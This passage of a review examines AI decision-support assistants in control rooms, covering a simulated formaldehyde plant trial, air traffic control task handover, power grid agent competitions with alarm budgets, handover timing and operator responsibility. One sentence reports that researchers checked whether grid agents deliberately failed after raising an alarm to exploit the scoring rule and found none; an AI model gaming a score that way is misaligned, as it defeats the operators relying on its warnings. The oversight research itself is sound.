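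- The screen group had coloured alarms and read the procedures on a screen.
- The AI group had everything the screen group had, plus a box with advice from an AI assistant.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the assistant works. A probabilistic model based on the plant's physics detects a fault, sometimes before any alarm sounds, and selects the procedure steps that apply. If a step calls for a setting, a second program, trained by reinforcement learning for that fault, proposes an exact value. The assistant shows this value if it lies within the range the first model recommends, and otherwise shows the range.

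Participants had an hour of training and then dealt with three faults. In the tank fault, the methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed, and they had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the supply fault, the main nitrogen supply failed. They had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime to keep up the pressure. In the reactor fault, part of the cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. They had to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of an 18-minute run. The researchers assumed that a colleague in the field would have repaired the cooling by then.

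The analysis covers 87 people. It compares each group with the previous one, so each comparison tests the effect of one addition. The table gives the main statistically significant differences.

| Fault | Adding alarm priorities | Moving procedures to a screen | Adding the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Fewer alarms | Faster response | Faster first action and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Supply | None | Fewer poor recovery times, but also fewer of the best | Faster first action, response and recovery, more accurate settings, fewer alarms, milder consequences |
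| Reactor | Fewer failures, reactor under control for longer, less accurate settings | Fewer alarms acknowledged | More alarms acknowledged |

The assistant clearly made people faster at handling the tank and supply faults. Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" on these faults, but they rated it by recovery time alone, counting the fastest quarter of participants as optimal, so this only repeats the speed result.

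The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Amazu and colleagues measured how far each setting was from the midpoint of the range given in the written procedure. That target stayed fixed when plant conditions changed, so a sensible adjustment could count as an error. They also replaced six missing values with zero, which is a perfect score on this measure.

### Success and failure in the alarm flood

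Keeping the plant safe matters more than speed. Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's probability of success with a Bayesian network and a logistic regression. In the tank fault, both models gave every group a probability of at least 94%. The estimates for the other two faults were lower.

| Fault and model | Baseline | Paper | Screen | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
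| Supply, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reactor, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Reactor, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

For the reactor fault, the AI group ranks third in the Bayesian network but first in the logistic regression, probably because the models treat the groups differently. The regression has a single coefficient for group, which assumes that each added form of support changes the odds of failure by the same amount in the same direction. It was therefore very unlikely to rank paper procedures above the AI assistant. The Bayesian network can give each group its own success rate for each fault, so its estimates are the better guide here.

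Even so, the network's estimates do not show that the assistant did harm. With 23 people in the paper group and 21 in the AI group, the 21-point difference between them has a standard error of about 14.5 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 49 points in favour of paper to 7 points in favour of the AI. When the screen and AI groups were compared directly, their failure rates did not differ significantly for any fault.

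In the reactor fault, the hardest situation, there is stronger evidence for alarm priorities than for the AI assistant. The priorities, a simple colour code, significantly reduced failures, and participants noticed the benefit. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports how participants rated the help they had in telling important alarms from minor ones during this fault. On a five-point scale, the baseline group rated it at 2.19 and the paper group at 4.14.

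Several things could explain why the assistant helped so little with the reactor. The developers had modelled only part of the process for that fault. The journal version of the paper by Abbas and colleagues also shows that the recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, so participants had to keep making abrupt adjustments while new alarms sounded. For the tank fault, by contrast, they mainly had to find one suitable nitrogen flow.

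### How participants used the advice

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports observations that suggest further reasons. Several people did not notice the assistant's suggestions straight away, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the assistant only when they realised time was short. Others tried to follow both, but the assistant gave a shortened version of the same procedure, so the two sometimes seemed to conflict, and people then stopped using the assistant.

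Eye-tracking recordings show similar differences within the AI group. Abbas and colleagues describe one participant who looked almost only at the assistant's procedure, another who also used its exact settings, a third who kept to the on-screen procedures, and a fourth who compared the assistant's guidance with the on-screen procedures. The participant who preferred the on-screen procedures recovered more slowly and had more alarms than one who used the assistant fully. These pairs are hand-picked, but they show that the AI group's average combines people who used the assistant with people who largely ignored it.

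During the reactor fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none of them did. If people facing many alarms at once cannot follow a supervisor's direct instruction, they may not follow an assistant's suggestions either.

Some failures were unrelated to advice. One participant who meant to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue. In a group of 21, one such slip changes the success rate by nearly five percentage points.

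### What predicted a correct response

Amazu and colleagues also examined whether a control room could predict failures from records it already keeps, without fitting operators with eye trackers. In the Bayesian network, the number of alarms was the most informative measure, followed by which fault the participant faced. The number of alarms acknowledged, the number of detailed plant displays opened and the response time were slightly informative. In the logistic regression, people who opened more displays were less likely to fail, other things being equal.

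One of the assistant's clearest effects was a faster first control action, but the time to that action was not a useful predictor in either model. An assistant can make people act sooner without making them more likely to succeed, at least when the fault leaves enough time.

The network correctly classified 89.5% of test cases as successes or failures. Always predicting success would have been right in 72% of cases, and predicting failure only for the reactor fault would have been right in about 82%. Operators' behaviour and the alarm count therefore added around seven percentage points of accuracy over using the type of fault alone. The network missed 22% of the failures.

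It would probably do worse as a live warning system. The researchers counted alarms over the whole run, and an overheating reactor sets off alarms, so part of the link between alarms and failure must come from failures causing alarms. To test a real warning system, they would have to use only the data available several minutes before the outcome.

When questionnaire answers were added to the model, participants' ratings of their own situation awareness became the strongest predictor, and the number of alarms dropped out. However, participants gave these ratings after each run, and those who had just seen the reactor overheat were likely to conclude that they had not understood the situation. Ratings of training and familiarity with control rooms did not help predict who would fail.

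### Workload and awareness with the assistant

The assistant affected workload less than it affected speed. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that it can improve performance and reduce workload. But of the six aspects of workload on the questionnaire, only frustration was significantly lower with the assistant, and the overall score did not differ significantly.

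Physiological measurements give some further support. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 people with the assistant and 20 without it. Pupils widen with mental effort, and during critical alarms they averaged about 3.3 mm with the assistant and 3.5 to 3.6 mm without it, a significant difference. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. The paper's summary suggests that the benefit was greatest in complex situations, but the difference in pupil size was about the same for all three faults. Pupils also respond to light, and the groups were looking at different parts of the screen, so brightness may account for some of the difference.

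People seem to have had poorer situation awareness with the assistant. They rated themselves about as well informed as people without it, but scored significantly lower when researchers questioned them during the task. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* describes this as a trade-off and warns that people may come to depend on the assistant's guidance.

The comparison is flawed because the groups did not answer all the same questions. According to *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, early in a run, people without the assistant had to say which of two alarms needed checking first and why, while those with it had to say what the assistant's message was about. Later, both groups had to explain what would change in the plant after their action. The AI group scored lower on that question too, so the difference in questions cannot explain the whole result.

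Lower awareness did no visible harm in the tank and supply faults, where the assistant's advice was sound and complete. It would matter more if the advice were wrong, because the operator would need to recognise the mistake and find another remedy.

### One experiment in several papers

These results come from a single experiment. At least seven publications draw on the same participants, including Amazu, Mietkiewicz and Abbas (2024), which describes the dataset. Counting them as separate studies would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

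The publications are also inconsistent in places. Abbas and colleagues give a total of 47 participants in the screen and AI groups, but list 23 in one and 25 in the other, which makes 48. Their preprint reports better overall performance without the assistant, while the journal version reports the opposite, and neither explains the change. Someone may have read the scale backwards, since the rating depends on recovery time, where lower is better. The comparisons in *Managing the unexpected* agree with the journal version for the tank and supply faults. The preprint's summary also reports that the assistant increased situation awareness, but its results section reports that awareness was lower.

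### What a trial with students can show

Most of the 92 participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and they had an hour of training on the plant. Experienced operators might gain less from the assistant in simple faults because they already know the steps, but they might use it better in an alarm flood because they know which alarms to ignore. Students also have few established habits, so they are less likely than professionals to reject advice because they prefer another remedy. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how often experienced operators would override such an assistant.

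Experience would not remove all of the difficulty, as some of the licensed crews at Halden showed when they overlooked the stuck gauges.

Abbas and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used an assistant to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The assistant reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. Finding the right procedure is a narrower task than controlling a plant through an accident, and the participants were again not licensed operators.

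Studies with working operators have often not tested whether they decide better with advice than without it. Neither the user evaluation of GridOptions nor the MAHALO trials did. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) combines measures of trust, mental effort and usability to evaluate a tool that recommends how to prepare a power grid for the loss of equipment. It reports a trial with one pilot participant, which is enough to find problems with the tool but not to estimate its effect on performance.

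The formaldehyde trial has another limit, which would have remained even with professional participants. The researchers treated the assistant's advice as the best available and did not deliberately make it wrong. The trial therefore provides some evidence about *c*, the chance of staying safe when the advice is right, but none about *w*, the chance of staying safe when it is wrong.

### More automation and recovery from failure

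Research on older kinds of automation provides more evidence on *w*. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action, or does more within a stage. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, as an assistant that issues advisories does.

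Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In the two easier faults of the formaldehyde study, operators worked faster and had lower awareness, which fits the first half of the pattern, but the results can't show whether the second half holds.

Jamieson and Skraaning tested for the predicted trade-off with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). They concluded that results from simpler laboratory tasks may not apply to work as complex as running a nuclear plant.

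Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment was not a proper test. They argued that it did not measure routine performance and may have had too few operators to reveal an effect. They also objected to the choice of automation and to how the experiment measured situation awareness. They added that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern.

Both results could be right. In a typical laboratory task, the automation does most of the task, and a participant who stops paying attention has no other source of information. A nuclear crew has alarms, procedures, colleagues and years of training, and the automated function may be a small part of its work. Raising the degree of automation would then change the crew's awareness very little. But a small simulator trial can also miss a real effect when crews differ greatly, as they did at Halden.

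Operators may also stay more aware if the displays show what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson examined this with professional operators in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021) and found that transparency could improve performance, but the benefit depended on the kind of automation. This kind of transparency differs from explaining a single recommendation. Operators who can see which valves a controller is moving may notice a failure even if the controller never reports one.

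Suppose that an operator working alone keeps the system safe 95% of the time, to use invented figures. With an assistant, the operator keeps it safe 98% of the time when the advice is right and 65% of the time when it is wrong. The team does better than the operator alone only if

*0.98 × p + 0.65 × (1 − p) > 0.95*

which requires the assistant to be right in more than about 91% of cases. If the operator loses skill and the 65% falls to 40%, the assistant has to be right in about 95% of cases. A product that was worth using in its first year could therefore make the control room less safe in its fifth, although the software had not changed.

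Operators lose skill more slowly than they lose awareness, so a two-hour trial cannot detect the loss of skill. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from daily work in medicine. It covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may have contributed to the decline.

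Control-room operators could lose skill faster or more slowly than these doctors. Operators encounter serious faults far less often, so they have less practice to lose, but many also train regularly on simulators. A control room could measure any loss of skill by switching off the assistant in some simulator sessions and comparing the results with those from before it was introduced.

### When people with AI beat the better of the two

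Most of these trials compare people with an assistant to people without one. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) sets a higher standard by comparing people and AI together with whichever of the two did better alone. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone, by 0.64. For example, if people are right 70% of the time, the AI 85% and the two together 80%, the team does better than people alone but would be right more often if it always followed the AI.

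When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone, presumably because they rejected good advice more often than they caught bad advice. Combinations also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Few of the experiments included creative tasks, so the evidence on those is thinner.

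Choosing a remedy for an overloaded line is a decision, which suggests that control rooms belong with the tasks that had less favourable results. But the typical decision in these experiments was a single judgement with a known answer, such as how to classify an image. Participants did not have to watch a changing process, telephone another control centre or deal with the results of an earlier choice. The experiments also predate the most capable language models of 2026. A better AI may raise the team's performance while making it harder for the team to beat the AI alone.

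According to Abbas and colleagues, the assistant's control program could bring the simulated formaldehyde plant back to normal by the best route if it acted alone or if people followed its values exactly. People who departed further from those values took longer to return the plant to normal. The AI alone might well have beaten the team at adjusting a valve during a fault the program covers. But it could not repair the cooling system in the reactor fault. Somebody had to report the problem and send a colleague into the plant, so the comparison between the team and the AI alone does not apply to that fault.

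## Who acts, and when the assistant hands over

In the formaldehyde trial, the assistant recommended steps and the participants carried them out. Designers can also let an assistant act by itself, on some tasks or on everything until it runs into trouble. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three modes of control. In "AI-assisted full human control", the software gathers information and may suggest decisions, but only the operator acts. In joint decision-making, operator and software can each observe, decide and act, so each needs to track what the other is doing. In full AI-based control, the operator directs a set of simple automatic functions and ideally never has to intervene in them.

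GridOptions belongs to the first mode, and the framework allows the others only once the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. Under full AI-based control, the system must also be able to fall back to less automation after a fault, so that people can intervene in detail. Operators would then take over a faulty system, possibly after a period with little to do.

### Five working arrangements

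The three modes leave open how work passes between operator and assistant. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can notice an error | Time left to correct it | If operators use it differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator decides with advice | The operator, before anything happens | Until the last time to decide | One operator checks every advisory and another accepts them all, so errors get through on some shifts only |
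| The assistant acts unless vetoed | The operator, if free to look | The veto period, then only if the action is reversible | A busy operator approves by default |
| They divide the tasks in advance | Whoever has the task, since the other may not be watching | Until the error affects the other's tasks | Operators who swap tasks give the assistant work it was not tested on |
| Tasks move with workload | The operator, at a busy moment | Until the assistant starts the task | Operators who take tasks back have more to do at the peak |
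| The assistant acts and calls for help | Mainly the assistant itself | Whatever remains after the alarm | Operators who respond slowly may take over too late |

Whether an assistant needs approval or acts unless vetoed matters most when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 95% of them right, and a busy operator leaves 200 unanswered. If the assistant needs approval, the control room loses about 190 good actions. If it acts unless vetoed, about ten bad actions go ahead. The veto arrangement does better unless a bad action does more than 19 times as much harm as missing a good one. An instruction that turns one aircraft towards another could easily do that much harm.

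### Dividing flights in advance

Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. It is developing a shared airspace in which a computer would fully control simple, routine flights while controllers keep the complex ones. Each flight would be assigned to either the controller or the computer, so the two would not share authority over a single aircraft. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) studied this idea with the centre's controllers.

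In the first simulator experiment, controllers chose which flights to hand to the automation and mostly ignored the on-screen suggestions. Most also rejected a division by area, with the automation controlling one sector and the controller the next. They preferred to divide flights by how each one interacted with other traffic.

A later experiment compared a scheme based on interactions with a simpler one based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the interaction-based scheme, which was also slightly more efficient. Under either scheme, an aircraft controlled by the computer could come into conflict with one controlled by the controller, and each side might then wait for the other to act. De Rooij concludes that such conflicts would be rarer if the automation could give the same instructions as controllers and followed the same agreements with neighbouring centres.

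Controllers also rated the complexity of individual flights that the researchers had added to pictures of real traffic. They differed on many flights but reliably identified the simplest and the most complex. Dividing flights between controllers and software may therefore need less tailoring to individuals than advising which aircraft to turn, a choice on which the Swedish participants were barely more consistent than chance. Controllers would mostly disagree about the flights of intermediate complexity. If they could hand over any flight, they might give the ones they found most troublesome to software tested on routine traffic.

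### Moving tasks as workload changes

CODA, short for COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant, is a European project that moves tasks during a shift instead of fixing the division beforehand. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe its three modes:

- In Manual mode, the assistant monitors traffic and informs the controller.
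- In Proactive-Light mode, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval.
- In Proactive-Strong mode, it takes over the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

The controller can reclaim a task until the assistant starts to carry it out. After that, the controller has to correct any mistake through normal procedures.

The assistant may take over only non-critical tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code (which identifies it on radar) or passing on routine weather information. Keeping aircraft apart, detecting and resolving conflicts, and handling emergencies always stay with the controller. The purpose of an instruction also matters. The assistant may suggest a speed change to smooth the traffic flow, but not to separate two aircraft. Even a routine task can be unsuitable for handover if the controller is deliberately delaying it as part of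 a plan that the software cannot detect.

To choose the mode, CODA rates traffic, pending tasks and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Sensors that record signals such as brain activity and heart rate provide the estimate of mental state, for which a high rating means a greater need for support. CODA rates each factor for the present and for the near future, and combines the two:

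*score = v × present level + (1 − v) × predicted level*

Here *v* is the weight given to the present. If *v* is 0.5, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give a score of 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines the mode. To prevent rapid switching, the mode changes only when the score stays beyond a threshold for a set time, and the threshold for increasing the assistant's role is higher than the one for reducing it.

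Because only the highest score counts, heavy traffic could trigger Proactive-Strong mode even for a controller who was coping well. That mode requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, but the estimate doesn't have to show strain. If the estimate becomes unreliable, the switching rule moves CODA to a less active mode, so a sensor that came loose at the busiest moment could leave the controller with more tasks to approve or do by hand.

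Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in three workshops with eight experienced controllers who work as instructors, along with some students. The two controllers at the last workshop called a proposed five-second veto period "much too short" and suggested ten or fifteen seconds. The MUFASA experiment supports them, because controllers there took more than five seconds on average to reject an advisory. But if the assistant took over four tasks a minute, one after another, fifteen-second veto periods would fill the whole minute.

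The controllers also wanted to see planned mode changes five or six minutes ahead, and did not want to lose time checking the assistant's work. But a veto protects against errors only if someone checks, so a controller who stops checking has in effect delegated the tasks completely, even though the assistant is still in the same mode.

The workshops produced design requirements but did not measure performance. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a March 2025 test in Madrid in which four controllers handled realistic simulated traffic and spoke by radio to people acting as pilots. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another and had two sudden peaks in a third. The prototype moved whole flights between controller and AI instead of individual tasks, so it is more like the Maastricht arrangement than the workshop design. At low autonomy the controller had to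 approve each transfer, and at high autonomy the system transferred flights automatically but the controller could take them back.

Vigilance and situation awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts during peak traffic. The number of flights handled did not measurably increase. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the time needed to learn the system and the need to monitor the flights under AI control. However, the CODA project's summary, which also covers a smaller simulation, lists an improvement in workload.

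The test shows that the arrangement can work in a simulator, but it included only four controllers, so it gives little idea of how the effects would vary between controllers. The forecasts of workload and fatigue used for the transfers matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time.

### A limited budget for alarms

An assistant that acts until it needs help has to recognise its own limits. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested this, one of a series that RTE organises. About 100 participants entered AI agents that ran a simulated power grid and had to warn an imaginary operator before they failed. Earlier competitions in the series had rewarded agents only for running the grid well. The agents had improved, but Marot (2022) argues in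 a set of slides that they were still far from good enough for operators to trust them to run a grid alone.

Each agent faced 24 week-long scenarios. An opponent program disconnected a power line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, and the run ended if any consumers lost power.

The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait about 16 hours before raising another. The agent also had to assign each alarm to one of three areas of the grid.

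An agent received an alarm score of 100 for a scenario it completed without failure, and −200 if it failed without a valid alarm. If it failed after a valid alarm, the published rule gave it

*100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × a*

Here *m* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and *a* is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. The best time was 35 minutes before the failure. An alarm in the last ten minutes did not count, because an operator would have no time to study the problem, and one more than an hour ahead was not specific enough. By this formula, an alarm 45 minutes ahead in the right area would score 60. (The scores reported for individual scenarios fit a more lenient version, with the fraction squared, which would give 84.)

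The overall score was

*0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating score*

An agent earned the same alarm score for a perfectly timed alarm before a blackout as for avoiding the blackout, so only the operating score rewarded it for avoiding one. Marot and colleagues looked for signs that agents had failed on purpose after raising an alarm and found none.

### How well the agents warned

The winning agent and the runner-up each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four.

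| Measure | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time without enough budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The two agents together failed seven times without a valid alarm. In six cases, their best alarm came just ten minutes before the failure, usually after the opponent had disconnected an important line. In the seventh, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and ran out of budget. It then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout, until the grid failed. The winner got through the same moment with four actions.

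The agents were poor at locating the problem. The scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area. Some of the good timing was also luck, because in two scenarios both agents would probably have raised another alarm if their budget had allowed it.

It can be harder to design a good alarm for a more capable agent. Marot and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line had been disconnected and another was overloaded. In 24 month-long scenarios, it gave 14 successful alarms for an agent that did nothing and 10 for one that searched for remedies. Adding a simulation of further line failures raised the totals to 21 and 13. An overload after a line failure usually leads to a blackout if the agent does nothing, but an active agent resolves many overloads itself, so alarms about them waste the alarm budget.

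The budget is a crude model of an operator. A useful alarm uses up as much of it as a false one, although the researchers assume that relevant warnings strengthen trust and irrelevant ones weaken it. The budget also recovers at the same rate for every operator, though someone alone on a night shift may have less attention to spare than a full team during the day. Testers could run the same agents with several budget sizes to see which agents depend on an operator who is usually available.

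In the 2023 competition, agents had to raise an alert when they expected to be unable to handle a line failure in the next hour, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a paper by Artelys, the winning company. The operator could then prepare before the line failed, whereas many of the alarms in 2021 had come just afterwards. Learning when to raise an alert is difficult because the agent seldom finds out whether an alert was justified. The documentation for Grid2Op, the competition's simulator, states that the reward for alerts is zero except after a blackout or an attack on a line.

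Artelys won because of its alerts, which scored 61.13 points, compared with 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two entrants. The runner-up ran the grid slightly better (61.93 points against 61.52) and wasted less renewable energy. Artelys thinks the interface between agent and operator is probably the most important unsolved problem. The competitions measured whether agents gave warnings, but not whether a person could have used them.

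### Planning with the operator

A grid operator can also take part while the software is still looking for a solution. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) worked with TenneT to design ways of doing this. They based the designs on two sessions in which operators in TenneT's control room explained their reasoning aloud.

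Their designs use the Joint Control Framework, a method that Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021 for drawing how people and machines share control. A diagram shows time from left to right and marks each point at which a person or the software perceives something, makes a decision or acts. The height of the mark shows which of six levels the step concerns. For a congested power grid, the levels from bottom to top are:

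1. Physical: the state of lines, transformers and switches.
2. Implementation: a specific sequence of actions and the limits on carrying it out.
3. Generic: a type of plan that operators can adapt to different situations.
4. Values: measures such as safety, efficiency and workload, and the trade-offs between them.
5. Goals: what the operator wants to achieve, such as having a backup plan.
6. Frames: what kind of situation this is, for example congestion or maintenance.

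The operators had more time for problems further in the future, but the forecasts were less certain. Koster and colleagues therefore designed three patterns.

In the real-time pattern, a piece of equipment has failed and the software reports a serious breach of the safety limits. The operator looks at plans the software has already calculated, then asks for a new calculation limited to one region and less than five minutes. The software shows the results with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses a plan.

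The intraday pattern covers problems expected later the same day. The operator notices that many good plans use the same layout at one substation, keeps that layout fixed and asks the software to optimise a second substation. After further rounds, the operator adopts a set of plans for use in stages. The software keeps testing the plans against new forecasts and warns the operator if they become less effective.

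In the day-ahead pattern, weather forecasts differ on where congestion will occur. The operator chooses two forecasts, and the software finds plans for each and tests them against the other forecast. If the operator finds a plan that works for both, they wait to carry it out because the forecasts could still change.

In all three patterns, operators guide the search as well as judge its results, so they can also misdirect it. If an operator limits the real-time search to the wrong region, the software may never show the best remedy. Two operators with the same problem may also set different limits and see different options. The software could help by running a wider search in the background and reporting any much better plan it finds.

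These patterns are proposals that still need testing under time pressure. In the real-time pattern, the operator goes through seven steps of perceiving, deciding or acting between getting the notification and choosing a plan, but the time limit applies only to the software's calculation. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) reports that operators increasingly have to react to congestion as it happens, which leaves them less time to find the best remedy.

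### One handover, minute by minute

For a handover to work, the operator needs time to understand the problem, decide what to do and act before the deadline. The latest useful alert is therefore at

*deadline − time to act − time to decide − time to understand*

Suppose an assistant running a grid detects an overloaded line at 14:00, and the line will disconnect at 14:15. The operator needs four minutes to understand the situation, five to use the software to compare remedies and one to choose. The switching action then takes three minutes. The 15-minute limit comes from the competition, and the five minutes for a calculation come from the TenneT pattern. The other figures are invented.

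The assistant could alert the operator immediately, or it could first try one or two remedies of its own, each taking five minutes.

| Step | Immediate alert | Alert after one failed attempt | Alert after two failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant detects the overload | 14:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Assistant alerts the operator | 14:00 | 14:05 | 14:10 |
| Operator understands the problem | 14:04 | 14:09 | 14:14 |
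| Operator has compared remedies | 14:09 | 14:14 | 14:19 |
| Operator decides | 14:10 | 14:15 | 14:20 |
| Action takes effect | 14:13 | 14:18 | 14:23 |

Only the immediate alert leaves enough time for the whole process. An alert would have to come by 14:02 to be useful, and the decision has to be made by 14:12.

After an alert at 14:05, the operator understands the problem by 14:09 and has three minutes left. That may be enough time to reject an obviously wrong recommendation, but not to work out a better one. After an alert at 14:10, the operator would have to decide two minutes before understanding the problem. If the assistant asks for approval of an action, the operator can only guess, so the approval is nominal and no longer depends on whether the recommendation is right. Always saying yes gives the same result as letting the assistant act alone, while always saying no loses the good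 actions along with the bad. The control room's log would record a human decision in either case, which makes blame harder to assign.

The latest useful alert also depends on the operator and the remedy. An experienced operator who understands the problem in two minutes could manage with an alert as late as 14:04. A colleague who needs seven minutes would need it by 13:59, before the overload begins. If the remedy were a cut in imports that took ten minutes, as on the night of the Italian blackout, even the operator in the table would need an alert by 13:55, so the assistant would have to predict the overload rather than detect it.

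Designers have to balance the need for early alerts against the operator's limited attention. The winning agent in the 2021 competition did not raise an alarm if it predicted that its own actions would clear an overload. This avoids unnecessary interruptions but leaves the operator less time to respond if the prediction is wrong.

A control room could use its simulator to find out when operators start approving recommendations without really checking them. Testers would include some wrong recommendations and vary the time between the alert and the deadline. With enough time, operators should approve a much larger share of the right recommendations than of the wrong ones. If they approve both equally often with only two minutes to decide, an approval step that short provides no protection against the assistant's errors. The test would need to include slower operators as well as fast ones.

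## Who is responsible for a joint decision

In the handover example, an operator who received the alert at 14:10 had two minutes to approve a remedy but needed four just to understand the problem. Suppose the operator approves a wrong recommendation from the assistant at 14:11, and at 14:15 the line disconnects and a town loses power. The log shows that a person approved the action, but whether that person was responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

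### Cause, duty, blame and liability

People cause an outcome if they make a difference to it. The operator's approval may not have made a difference, because the line would also have disconnected if the operator had refused. The designers did make a difference, by letting the assistant try two remedies of its own before raising the alert.

Each party's duty depends on its role. The operator had a duty to keep the line within its limits, the employer to staff the control room and train its operators, and the designers to test the alert.

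Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly, and newspapers or colleagues can blame a person who doesn't deserve it. Legal liability means the law makes someone pay for damage or punishes them for it. In many countries an employer can be liable for an employee's mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, draw a similar distinction and explain that operators can have a duty but little influence. They may lack authority, as the Swiss operator did over the Italian pumps in 2003. The automation may be too opaque for them to control. Or they may have full authority to override it, but chance and the quality of the automation rarely let them change the outcome. In each case they may still be fully liable under the law.

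### Operators as a crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the operator nearest to the accident can take the blame, even if they had little control, while the technology's reputation is protected. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Workers had also left valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked a backup supply, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators couldn't read the water level directly and had to infer it from a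 tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. The president's commission of inquiry found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but it also concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that the maintenance workers were trying to fix, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

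In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling stopped working. A pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. When the nose rose too far, the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, and this aircraft still had the old ones.

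Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. By their standard, an autopilot that disconnects has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is left to blame. The power grid competitions had the same gap, because they scored an agent's warnings without checking whether a person could have used them.

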